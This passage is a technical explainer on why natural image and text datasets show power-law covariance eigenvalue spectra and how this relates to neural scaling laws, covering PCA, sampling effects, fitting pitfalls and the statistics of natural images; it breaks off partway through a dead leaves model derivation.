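# Why natural datasets have power-law covariance spectra, and why random data does not reproduce neural scaling laws

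## What are a dataset's eigenvalue spectrum and a neural scaling law?

A neural scaling law is an empirical pattern in which a neural network's error on unseen examples falls as a power of the amount of training data or of the network's size, often over several orders of magnitude. A dataset's eigenvalue spectrum, a much older concept from statistics, is a ranked list of numbers that describes how unevenly the data vary in different directions. For photographs and text, these numbers also fall off roughly as a power law. Theorists have tried, mostly since 2020, to derive the power law in the error from the power law in the data.

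### Covariance and its eigenvalues

A dataset can be written as a table with $T$ rows and $N_{\text{in}}$ columns. Each row is one sample, such as a photograph, and each column is one input feature, such as the brightness of one pixel. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $N_{\text{in}} = 3{,}072$. Text must first be converted to numbers. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) converted Wikipedia articles using the embedding of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. The embedding turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of 768 numbers.

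Now subtract from every column its mean, so that $x_{it}$ measures how far feature $i$ of sample $t$ lies from the average. The feature covariance matrix is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{it}\,x_{jt}.$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of the individual features. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two features tend to be above their averages together, negative when one tends to be above its average while the other is below, and near zero when they have no linear relation.

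An image of only two pixels is enough to see what the eigenvalues of this matrix measure. Give each pixel variance 1 and let their correlation be $\rho$:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector $(1, 1)$ gives $(1+\rho)$ times the same vector, and multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(1-\rho)$ times that vector. These vectors are the eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix scales without turning, and $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$ are their eigenvalues. Both pixels brighten together along the first direction, while one brightens as the other darkens along the second. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so $\rho$ might be 0.9. The eigenvalues are then 1.9 and 0.1, so 95% of the variance is in the overall brightness and 5% is in the contrast between the pixels. At $\rho = 0$ both eigenvalues equal 1, and the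 variance is the same in every direction. The eigenvalues always sum to 2, because correlation changes how the variance is divided between the directions but not the total.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same for any number of features. It finds the direction, a vector $a$ of length 1, along which the data have the largest variance $a^{\top} C a$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, use a Lagrange multiplier to hold the length at 1 and show that $a$ must satisfy $Ca = \lambda a$. The direction is therefore an eigenvector of $C$, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Each later direction has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The variances in order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, are the eigenvalue spectrum. They add up to the total variance of the original features, so $\lambda_i$ divided by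 that total is the share of the variance along direction $i$.

Jolliffe and Cadima's worked example uses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first direction, roughly the overall size of a tooth, accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and the second, an aspect of its shape, accounts for 16.7%. People usually use PCA on spectra like this one, with a few large eigenvalues, then a gap, then a remainder small enough to discard. Maloney and colleagues point out that image and text spectra have no such gap, so there is no natural place to cut them off.

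### Population and sample spectra

The table holds a finite number of samples from some source. The eigenvalues of the source's true covariance matrix form the population spectrum, which nobody observes directly. People compute the sample spectrum from the table, and it can differ a good deal from the population spectrum.

If the number of features stays fixed while the number of samples grows without limit, the sample eigenvalues converge to the population ones. When the two numbers are comparable, the sample eigenvalues spread out more widely than the population ones (Johnstone and Paul, 2018, *PCA in High Dimensions*). In one of that paper's illustrations, every population eigenvalue equals 1, but the 100 sample eigenvalues range over an order of magnitude.

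The two-pixel image shows a mild version of this. Suppose the true correlation is zero and there are 100 samples. The measured correlation will typically be about 0.1 in size by chance, which makes the sample eigenvalues about 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 1. With thousands of features, chance correlations can add up along far more directions, and PCA picks out the directions where they add up most. For isotropic data, whose features are independent and have equal variance, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the shape of the spread of the sample eigenvalues in terms of the ratio of features to samples.

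Small samples also produce eigenvalues that are exactly zero. $T$ samples span at most $T$ directions. Every sample has coordinate zero along any direction perpendicular to all of them, so the variance there is zero. At most $T$ of the $N_{\text{in}}$ eigenvalues can therefore be nonzero. Subtracting the mean lowers this limit to $T-1$, because the centred samples sum to zero and any one of them follows from the rest. Jolliffe and Cadima mention a genomics dataset with 59 individuals and 21,225 variables. Its sample spectrum has at most 58 nonzero eigenvalues, and the other 21,167 are zero because there are so few individuals, regardless of how the variables really vary.

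### Power laws by rank and by density

A power-law spectrum has the form

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_1\, i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \log \lambda_i = \log \lambda_1 - (1+\alpha)\log i.$$

The second equation shows that a power law is a straight line with slope $-(1+\alpha)$ when both axes are logarithmic, which is why spectra are plotted that way. Doubling the rank always multiplies the eigenvalue by $2^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which is one quarter when $\alpha = 1$. The exponent is written as $1+\alpha$ because the sum of the eigenvalues beyond rank $k$ falls as $k^{-\alpha}$ when the spectrum continues far enough. This sum is the variance remaining beyond rank $k$, and it matters for learning.

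In an exponential spectrum, by contrast, each step of one rank multiplies the eigenvalue by a constant factor, so the curve bends downwards ever more steeply on log-log axes. For example, $i^{-2}$ and $10^{-i/5}$ both equal 0.01 at rank 10, but at rank 100 the power law has fallen to $10^{-4}$ and the exponential to $10^{-20}$. Directions beyond the first few dozen therefore contribute almost no variance in the exponential spectrum, while in the power-law spectrum they still add a little at every scale.

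Other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, can also look nearly straight on log-log axes over a limited range, so a straight stretch does not prove a true power law. Maloney and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their theory needs only an approximate power law.

Spectra also appear in the literature as densities, which count how many eigenvalues lie near each value $\lambda$. The conversion takes two lines. In a ranked power law, the number of eigenvalues larger than $\lambda$ is the rank at which the curve reaches $\lambda$, and solving for that rank gives $i = (\lambda_1/\lambda)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. The density is the rate at which this count grows as $\lambda$ decreases:

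$$n(\lambda) = -\frac{di}{d\lambda} \propto \lambda^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}.$$

Maloney and colleagues write the same relation as $\alpha = (2-\beta)/(\beta-1)$. A spectrum with $\alpha = 1$ has exponent 2 in a rank plot and 1.5 in a density plot, and these are easy to mistake for measurements of different things. The density exponent is also less sensitive to $\alpha$ than the rank exponent, since $\beta$ only falls from 2 to 1 as $\alpha$ goes from zero to infinity.

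### Learning curves and scaling laws

Test loss is a model's average error on examples outside its training set. In regression, the error is usually the squared difference between prediction and truth. For a language model, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Cross-entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A learning curve plots test loss against the number of training samples or against model size. A neural scaling law is a learning curve that follows a power law over a wide range, until some other resource limits further improvement.

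The best-known early measurements come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the network design behind current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. With plentiful data, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They then fitted a single formula to model size and data together. With $N$ for the number of parameters (not counting the embedding), $T$ for the number of training tokens, and $a_N$ and $a_T$ for the two loss exponents, it reads

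$$L(N,T) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{a_N/a_T} + \frac{T_c}{T}\right]^{a_T}.$$

The fit gave $a_N = 0.076$, $a_T = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4\times10^{13}$ and $T_c = 1.8\times10^{13}$. When the model is very large, the first term vanishes and the loss falls as $T^{-a_T}$; when data are unlimited, the second term vanishes and the loss falls as $N^{-a_N}$. Kaplan and colleagues put the ratio of exponents on only one term so that the loss would expand in whole powers of $1/T$ for large datasets, as one would expect if overfitting comes from sampling noise. They called this principle speculative and justified the formula by the quality of the fit, which was excellent except at the smallest dataset.

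Putting numbers into the formula makes its two regimes visible. These are the losses, in nats, that follow from the fitted constants:

| Training tokens | 100 million parameters | Unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.51 | 3.48 |
| 1 billion | 2.96 | 2.74 |
| 10 billion | 2.79 | 2.16 |
| Unlimited | 2.76 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, every tenfold increase in data divides the loss by 1.27, which is the power law. The smaller model starts with almost the same loss but plateaus at 2.76, and only a larger model can lower the loss further. The loss also plateaus when the dataset stays fixed and the model grows. Avoiding both plateaus requires increasing model size and data together, and in this fit a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much data.

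The zero in the bottom corner cannot be right, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but they saw no sign of it in their range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a different formula, usually known as the Chinchilla formula after the model they trained with it:

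$$L(N,T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{T^{b}},$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. They also concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, where Kaplan and colleagues had favoured much larger models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of that disagreement to the earlier study's small models and to its leaving the embedding out of the parameter count.

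Because of the offset $E$, the loss $L$ bends on log-log axes, and only the excess $L - E$ gives a straight line. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that omitting the offset can make a loss exponent look less than half its real size. They also report that the Chinchilla formula often fits worse than separate curves for each fixed model size or dataset size, where each curve is a power law plus an offset. In tests from *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's predictions for large training runs got worse the further those runs lay beyond the ones used for the fit. The evidence that loss declines steadily is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

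An explanation needs to account for why the decline appears for both images and text, even though pixels and words have little in common, but not for every input. Maloney and colleagues found no such scaling regime in the simplest solvable model, a linear regression on independent Gaussian features of equal variance. They attribute the difference to the power-law spectrum of natural data, which random numbers lack. Results from transformers complicate that account. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks over a random graph, data with no power laws, and the test loss still followed a scaling law.

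## What do the spectra of real image and text datasets look like?

Maloney and colleagues plotted the ranked eigenvalues of two datasets on logarithmic axes: CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 features, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with "good" or "featured" status, in the 768-dimensional GPT-2 embedding. In both plots, the eigenvalues lie close to a straight line from about rank 10, then drop steeply towards zero near the end of the spectrum. Maloney and colleagues describe the straight part as a few orders of magnitude long, which slightly overstates its length. The rank cannot exceed the number of features, so a line starting at rank 10 can span at most two and a half orders of magnitude in CIFAR-10 and just under two in WikiText.

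The position of the drop depends on the numbers of samples and features. With fewer samples than features, it comes near rank $T$, where $T$ is the number of samples, and adding samples lengthens the straight part until $T$ reaches the number of features. Maloney and colleagues also held the number of samples fixed, at 3,072 images or 768 tokens, and kept only some of the pixels or embedding components. Restoring features lengthened the straight part in the same way and shifted it slightly. In these two datasets, then, the power law continued until the rank approached the number of samples or features, whichever was smaller.

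Because the spectrum has no gap, the variance PCA captures grows gradually as more directions are kept. In an exact power law over 3,072 ranks with spectral exponent 1.3, about the value for CIFAR-10, the top 10 directions hold 63% of the variance, the next 90 hold 22%, the next 900 hold 12% and the remaining 2,072 hold 3%. Each tenfold increase in rank adds about half as much variance as the one before. Maloney and colleagues infer that the process behind the data has no natural cutoff between informative features and noise.

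### What a rank plot can hide

The slope of a rank plot depends on which ranks go into the fit. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, fitted a line to the CIFAR-10 eigenvalues between ranks 11 and 200. They found a spectral exponent of 1.35, and the line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in $\log \lambda_i$. Fitting ranks 1 to 100 instead gave 1.29, which lowers $\alpha$ from 0.35 to 0.29. If each power law continued, a thousandfold increase in rank would cut the remaining variance to 9% of its earlier value under the first fit and 13% under the second. Paquette and colleagues warn that slopes are comparable only when they are fitted over the same ranks.

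Sorting values by size can alone make them look nearly straight on a log-log plot. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) examines logits, the raw scores a language model gives to each candidate for the next token. In two models from the open Pythia family, the 500 largest logits fitted a power law in rank very well even with random, untrained weights. The exponent was about 0.20, close to the 0.3 of a synthetic Gaussian baseline. Training raised it to about 1.6. These results show that a good straight-line fit is possible without any learned structure, although logits are not covariance eigenvalues.

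The logarithmic axis also compresses most of the spectrum into a small part of the plot. In a plot of 3,072 eigenvalues, the 67% with ranks above 1,000 take up only 14% of the horizontal axis. A model of the spectrum can therefore appear to fit over most of the plot even if it is wrong about most of the eigenvalues.

Finite sampling also bends the spectrum. The blog post *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* plots eigenvalues by rank for artificial data with an exact power-law population spectrum and twice as many features as samples. The smallest nonzero eigenvalues fall below the power-law line. Nobody can tell by eye how much of the tail in a real dataset comes from sampling and how much from the data.

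### Comparing whole densities

The post therefore compares densities, which count every eigenvalue. If the population spectrum is an exact power law, an equation from random matrix theory predicts the density of the sample eigenvalues from the spectral exponent and the ratio $q$ of features to samples. The prediction accounts for finite sampling. On artificial Gaussian data with exponent 1.5, the measured density scattered evenly around the prediction, so a lopsided departure in real data is unlikely to come from the numerical method.

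These are the results for three natural datasets:

| Data | Features | $q$ in the theory curve | Spectral exponent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, raw pixels | 3,072 | 0.06 | slope of the largest eigenvalues | very poor |
| CIFAR-10, random ReLU map | 10,000 | 0.20 | 1.22–1.23 | good, except at small eigenvalues |
| MNIST, random ReLU map | 10,000 | near 1 | no clear value | poor |
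| WikiText, ReLU after embedding | about 8,000 | 1.14 | 1.00 | good, with oscillations |
| WikiText, ReLU after embedding | about 4,000 | 0.58 | 0.98 | good, with oscillations |

The raw CIFAR-10 result is the hardest to reconcile with the usual claim that natural datasets have power-law spectra. The rank plot starts out straight but then bends more like an exponential spectrum. Even after the post adjusts the lower cutoff of the theoretical spectrum to match the data, the theoretical and measured densities disagree badly. Sampling noise cannot account for the tail, because there are 50,000 images for 3,072 features.

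The CIFAR-10 spectrum fits a power law much better after a random nonlinear map, which multiplies each image by a random matrix to get 10,000 numbers and then applies a ReLU, setting the negative ones to zero. The fitted exponent of about 1.22 is plausible given the 1.35 that Paquette and colleagues measured on raw pixels, since they found that one random ReLU or tanh layer lowers the exponent by at most 0.26. So the best evidence for a power law in CIFAR-10 comes from the kind of features that a network computes from the pixels. Those are the features that matter for learning, but their spectrum depends on the map as well as the images.

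The map does not always help, and MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) is an example. Each image has 784 pixels, but the covariance matrix has a rank of only about 711, mostly because some pixels near the border are black in every image. After the map to 10,000 features, the spectrum still disagrees sharply with the theory at small eigenvalues.

The WikiText exponent is near 1, which makes $\alpha$ approximately zero, but Maloney and colleagues require a positive $\alpha$ for a scaling law. At $\alpha = 0$, the variance remaining beyond rank $k$ falls only logarithmically with $k$. A spectrum can therefore follow a power law very closely and still be at the edge of the range where the theory predicts a power-law learning curve.

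### Oscillations around the power law

Even the good fits miss in a patterned way. At small eigenvalues, the mapped CIFAR-10 density rises above the theoretical curve and falls below it about once per factor of ten in $\lambda$, and two such cycles are visible. WikiText has similar waves. *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* compares them with the waves around Zipf's law in word frequencies and suggests a modified power law,

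$$f(\lambda) = \lambda^{-\beta}\left[1 + A\sin\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{\log \lambda}{\log \lambda_*}\right)\right].$$

This power law keeps its form only when $\lambda$ is multiplied by an integer power of $\lambda_*$, whereas an ordinary power law keeps its form for any factor. This property is called discrete scale invariance. It could arise if the source of the data has discrete levels, as language does with letters, words and phrases. According to the post, the equivalent for images is less clear.

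Two cycles are not much evidence of discrete scaling. If the true density were a smooth curve slightly different from the theoretical one, the two could cross several times and produce similar waves. The idea would be more convincing if the period stayed the same across datasets and sample sizes.

### How the text result depends on tokens and embeddings

The spectrum of a text depends on the tokeniser as well as the embedding. The WikiText fits in the table use a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 8,000, made by merging frequent sequences of characters. A sample of 100,000 tokens contained only 7,216 distinct ones. Each repeat adds another copy of the same vector, which changes the weights in the covariance but adds no new direction. The useful sample size is therefore closer to 7,216 than to 100,000. Dividing the 8,000 features by 7,216 gives 1.11, near the fitted $q$ of 1.14. A larger vocabulary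 would change this ratio even for the same text.

Merging or splitting tokens would also change the token frequencies, and therefore the spectrum of the embedding covariance. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) proves, under assumptions about the embedding, that the $k$-th eigenvalue of this covariance is proportional to the probability of the $k$-th most frequent token.

Maloney and colleagues used a different tokeniser and a far smaller embedding, which GPT-2 had learned during training. Their WikiText spectrum therefore reflects the network as well as the text. Neither their experiments nor the post's varied only the tokeniser, so the size of its effect on the exponent is unknown.

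### Power law, broken power law or log-normal?

A log-normal distribution is the usual rival to a power law. In a log-normal spectrum, $\ln\lambda$ follows a bell curve with some mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The slope of its density on log-log axes is

$$\frac{d\log n}{d\log\lambda} = -1 - \frac{\ln\lambda - m}{s^2}.$$

This slope is constant for a power law, but for a log-normal it changes by $2.3/s^2$ with every factor of ten in $\lambda$, or only 0.14 when $s = 4$. With an exponent of 1.35, the CIFAR-10 eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 50 between ranks 11 and 200. Over that range, which contains just 190 eigenvalues, the slope of a log-normal with $s = 4$ would change by roughly 0.24. Standard tests for power laws are of limited use here because they assume independent draws, and the eigenvalues of one matrix depend on each other.

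In *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?*, Karimian, Mohades and Lederer (2026) compared several curves as fits to the spectra of image patches. They cut square patches from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of larger photographs, DIV2K and BSDS500, then fitted each curve to the spectrum of one group of patches and scored it on patches from other images. An exponential had 2.4 to 20 times the error of a power law. A broken power law, which has one exponent up to a certain rank and a steeper one after it, fit better than the single power law in all ten cases, reducing the error by a factor of 1.1 to 6.8. Its exponent was between 1.19 and 1.74 before the break and between 1.87 and 2.54 after it.

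So these image spectra steepen gradually, and a single exponent is only an approximation. Karimian and colleagues did not try a log-normal, which also steepens gradually on a rank plot and might also have fit better than the single power law. The broken power law's better fit is therefore not evidence for it over a log-normal.

Their results also show that the exponent depends on patch size. Patches of 8 × 8 pixels gave single-law exponents between 1.57 and 1.85, and 32 × 32 patches gave 1.24 to 1.38. The values for the larger patches agree well with the 1.29 to 1.35 for whole CIFAR-10 images, which are the same size. The break also moved outwards, from ranks 16–34 in the small patches to ranks 153–270 in the large ones. This fits Maloney and colleagues' guess that images with more pixels would have longer power laws, although a larger patch is not quite the same as a higher-resolution image.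 Beyond the fitted range, the spectra fall even faster, which Karimian and colleagues attribute to lens blur, camera processing and JPEG compression, all of which remove fine detail.

*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) also reports a rough power law in CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, and in patches from ImageNet, both 64 pixels wide. The individual pixels all had comparable variances, so the unevenness of the spectrum comes from the correlations between pixels, as in the two-pixel example. Power laws do not describe all natural signals equally well. When Karimian and colleagues ran the same test on music recordings, the power law's error was more than five times its worst error on images.

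Maloney and colleagues need only an approximate power law, as long as a steep drop follows it and the power-law part grows with the number of samples or features. The patch measurements support this approximation within the measured range. In the fitted windows, the ratio of the eigenvalues to a single power law varied by a factor of at most 2.42. The ratio of any sum of those eigenvalues to the matching power-law sum must stay within the same bounds, and the remaining variance depends on such sums. Extrapolation is riskier because, if the spectrum keeps steepening, an exponent measured at low ranks will understate how quickly the remaining variance shrinks at high ranks.

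### The activations of trained networks

Training can give a network's later layers a very different exponent from its inputs. Paquette and colleagues measured CIFAR-10's spectrum at each layer of three kinds of trained image classifier. Every layer had a nearly straight rank plot between ranks 11 and 200, but the exponent fell as low as 0.33 in the middle of one network and rose to between 1.40 and 1.53 in the last layers.

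Similar measurements on language models require access to the models' internals, so researchers make them on open models or on models they trained themselves. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed the covariance of last-layer activations in the OLMo-2 and Pythia families, in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and described the spectra as power laws. The exponent rose early in training, then fell, then rose again, even though the loss declined almost steadily.

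Li and colleagues also tested whether the small eigenvalues matter. On a multiple-choice science test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 97.0%. When they kept only the top 50 directions of its activations, the score fell to 30.8%, not far above guessing. When they removed only those 50 directions, it stayed at 97.0%. This strongly supports the view that directions can't be safely discarded just because their variance is low, at least in the activations of a trained model.

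The exponent also depends on how the model is trained, not only on the text. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained models of up to 3.57 billion parameters with different batch sizes (the amount of text processed before each weight update). Runs that reached the same loss had different activation spectra. Liu and colleagues measured the exponent over ranks 100–200 in their smallest models and 400–800 in their largest, so the exponents for different model sizes describe different parts of the spectrum.

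Widening a network mostly adds directions with small eigenvalues. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, varied the width $D$ of the feed-forward layers in models of 70 to 250 million parameters and counted the directions in use in two ways. A count based on entropy, which is sensitive to small eigenvalues, grew almost in proportion to $D$. The participation ratio $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which the large eigenvalues dominate, grew only as about $D^{0.4}$ to $D^{0.6}$. An exact power law would produce both patterns if its spectral exponent $1+\alpha$ were between 0.7 and 0.8, because for exponents between 0.5 and 1 the entropy count grows as $D$ and the participation ratio as $D^{2-2(1+\alpha)}$. This estimate is rough because the fits for the participation ratio are noisy, but it again puts $\alpha$ below zero.

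Departures from the power law may also be informative. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) studied 25 text models, looking for ways to pick a model's most useful layer without labelled data. The quality of a single power-law fit to a layer's spectrum predicted the layer's usefulness better than the exponent's closeness to 1 did. Their selection score favours the layers with the worst fit.

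## Why do natural images have power-law spectra?

The power law in photographs follows from two approximate symmetries. Shifting or rescaling every image in a large collection hardly changes the collection's statistics. Because of the shift symmetry, the principal directions are waves, and the scale symmetry makes their variance fall as a power of frequency. The scale symmetry is harder to explain, and researchers have given competing answers.

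### Shifted images and Fourier waves

Suppose that the covariance between two pixels depends only on the displacement $\mathbf{u}$ between them and not on where in the image they lie. Call it $C(\mathbf{u})$. Now multiply the covariance matrix by a wave $e^{i\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}}$, which is shorthand for a sine and a cosine of the same frequency:

$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}'} C(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\,e^{i\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}'} = e^{i\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}} \sum_{\mathbf{u}} C(\mathbf{u})\,e^{-i\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{u}} = S(\mathbf{k})\,e^{i\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}}.$$

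The second sum does not depend on the position $\mathbf{x}$, so the result is the same wave multiplied by the number $S(\mathbf{k})$. The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue $S(\mathbf{k})$. $S(\mathbf{k})$ is also the power spectrum, the Fourier transform of the pixel correlation function, and it gives the variance of the image ensemble at each spatial frequency. The two-pixel image is the smallest example, and its two eigenvectors are a constant and the highest-frequency wave.

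The argument is exact only for an image whose opposite edges join up, and those of photographs don't. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, tested it on STL-10, a set of object photographs, in greyscale at 96 × 96 pixels. The mean and standard deviation were nearly the same at every pixel, except that the tops of the images were slightly brighter. The covariance between different waves was close to zero, except among the purely horizontal and vertical ones. Randono attributes that exception mainly to the mismatched edges, and partly to cropping and to upright objects such as tree trunks and buildings.

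### Rescaled images and the exponent

For the second symmetry, suppose that stretching every image by a factor $\sigma$ changes the correlation function only by a constant factor, $C(\sigma r) = \sigma^{-\eta}\,C(r)$, where $r$ is the distance between two pixels. Then $C(r) \propto r^{-\eta}$. Substituting $\mathbf{v} = k\mathbf{r}$ in the Fourier transform, with $\hat{\mathbf{k}}$ for the direction of the wave, gives the power spectrum:

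$$S(k) = \int C(r)\,e^{-i\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{r}}\,d^2r = k^{-2}\int C(v/k)\,e^{-i\hat{\mathbf{k}}\cdot\mathbf{v}}\,d^2v = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}.$$

The two dimensions of the image contribute a factor of $k^{-2}$, and the relation $C(v/k) = k^{\eta}\,C(v)$ contributes a factor of $k^{\eta}$, so the spectrum is proportional to $1/k^{2-\eta}$. Under exact scale invariance, with no change in contrast, $\eta = 0$ and the spectrum is proportional to $1/k^2$.

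To turn frequency into rank, count the waves. If $k$ is measured in cycles per image, the possible waves form a square grid in the frequency plane with one wave per unit area, so about $\pi k^2$ of them have a frequency below $k$. Power falls with frequency, so this count is the rank: $i \approx \pi k^2$, or $k \propto i^{1/2}$. Hence

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-(2-\eta)/2}, \qquad 1+\alpha = 1 - \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

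The rank exponent is always half the exponent of the power spectrum.

Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, measured $\eta$ in photographs of a New Jersey wood in springtime. They took 45 images at a focal length of 15 mm, each covering 15 degrees of the visual field, and 25 at 80 mm, each covering 3 degrees. They analysed the logarithm of brightness in these images, which were all 256 × 256 pixels. The spectra from the two sets overlapped on a single line over about 2.5 orders of magnitude in frequency, with $\eta = 0.19 \pm 0.01$. The same frequency corresponds to a different pixel spacing in each set, so the pixel grid is unlikely to have produced the line. They also averaged the images over blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels, and the histogram of contrasts kept its shape at every block size once they rescaled its width. They stress that this invariance holds for the collection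 of images, but not necessarily for a single photograph.

The implied spectral exponent is $1 - 0.19/2 \approx 0.9$, so $\alpha$ is about $-0.1$, just below the positive values that Maloney and colleagues' theory requires. Each doubling of frequency quadruples the number of waves, so a $1/k^2$ spectrum has equal variance in every octave. With $\eta = 0.19$, each octave has 14% more variance than the one below it. Increasing the camera's resolution would therefore keep adding variance, and the variance beyond a given rank would depend on the resolution of the images.

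### Why benchmark images have steeper spectra

The small images that machine-learning researchers use have clearly steeper spectra than the images of the wood. CIFAR-10's rank exponent of 1.29 to 1.35 corresponds to a power spectrum of about $k^{-2.6}$ to $k^{-2.7}$. For STL-10, Randono found a power spectrum of about $k^{-3}$, which corresponds to a rank exponent of 1.5.

Part of the gap probably comes from what the photographs show. Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, used 214 photographs of urban and rural scenes around Bristol, in which every pixel had a hand-assigned category. They averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, tracked how much neighbouring blocks differed, and inferred a power spectrum for each kind of scene:

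| Images | Power spectrum | Implied spectral exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | $k^{-1.0}$ | 0.5 |
| Road | $k^{-1.4}$ | 0.7 |
| Vegetation | $k^{-1.8}$ | 0.9 |
| Woodland (Ruderman and Bialek) | $k^{-1.81}$ | 0.9 |
| Man-made objects | $k^{-2.3}$ | 1.15 |
| STL-10 (Randono) | $k^{-3}$ | 1.5 |

Vegetation in Bristol and woods in New Jersey have similar exponents, but the exponent varies with the kind of image. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images show animals and vehicles that often fill much of the frame, whereas Ruderman and Bialek turned their camera until no nearby object was in view. If CIFAR-10 had the same spectrum as Lee and colleagues' man-made objects, its exponent would be less than half as far from the woodland value.

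Downsampling steepens the spectrum only slightly. Replacing blocks of pixels with their averages weakens short waves, but in an image 32 pixels wide it lowers the power of a wave with 8 cycles by only 19%, and of a wave with 2 cycles by about 1%. Those frequencies correspond roughly to ranks 200 and 11, the ends of the CIFAR-10 fit, so the difference adds about 0.07 to the exponent. Lens blur and JPEG compression, which Karimian and colleagues suspected in their photographs, also steepen the spectrum, by an unknown amount.

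Image borders matter most for small images. Waves longer than the image appear within it as a change in overall brightness or a gradual brightness gradient. They add variance to the first few principal directions, which makes the start of the rank plot steeper. This could be why Karimian and colleagues found higher exponents for 8 × 8 pixel patches than for 32 × 32 ones.

Colour is an unlikely cause. A colour image has one spectrum for brightness and two weaker ones for colour differences, and merging spectra that follow the same power law gives another with the same exponent. STL-10 was also steep in greyscale. The brightness scale seems to matter little too. When Ruderman later made every pixel in the woodland images either black or white, $\eta$ rose only from 0.19 to 0.20, as Batterman and Woodward (2025) recount in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*.

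The remaining factor is the fitting range. Because rank grows as the square of frequency, ranks 11 to 200 cover only a factor of 4.3 in frequency. In a greyscale image 32 pixels wide, they correspond to wavelengths between about an eighth and a half of the image's width. Lee and colleagues found that scale invariance breaks down at about these distances. In some 4,000 Dutch photographs, the pixel correlations followed a power law with $\eta = 0.19$ at separations of 2 to 32 pixels. Beyond about a tenth of the image's size, the mean squared difference between pixels grew linearly with distance, perhaps because of the sky. Linear growth in every direction would correspond to a spectrum of $k^{-3}$. Tiny images of whole scenes may therefore show mainly the frequencies at which scale invariance has begun to fail. Shrinking the woodland photographs to 32 pixels and recomputing their eigenvalues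 would help separate this effect from that of the subject matter.

### A collage of independent objects

Chen (2005), in *On the Statistics of Natural Images*, explains that scale invariance is not a trivial result of photographing things from many distances, because no change of viewpoint shrinks the whole picture by a single factor. For example, stepping back 10 metres halves the apparent size of a tree that was 10 metres away, but shrinks one that was 100 metres away by only 9%.

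The best-known explanation comes from a 1997 paper by Daniel Ruderman. Batterman and Woodward describe its model as a person wandering over an infinite plane, repeatedly picking a cardboard shape at random, painting it a random grey and dropping it on the ground. Later pieces cover earlier ones. Models of this kind are called dead leaves models, and Georges Matheron introduced them in 1968 to study materials.

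If the shapes are circles, the correlation between two pixels takes only a few steps to derive. Let $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities that the next circle covers neither pixel, exactly one, or both, and let the greys $b$ average zero. When circles already cover the plane many layers deep, one more circle cannot change the average statistics, so the correlation before it lands equals the correlation afterwards:

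$$C(r) = P_0\,C(r) + P_1\cdot 0 + P_2\,\langle b^2\rangle \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(r) = \langle b^2\rangle\,\frac{P_2}{P_1+P_2}.$$

The zero is there because a circle that covers only one pixel gives that pixel a grey unrelated to the other pixel's. The final fraction is the probability that both pixels show the same object.

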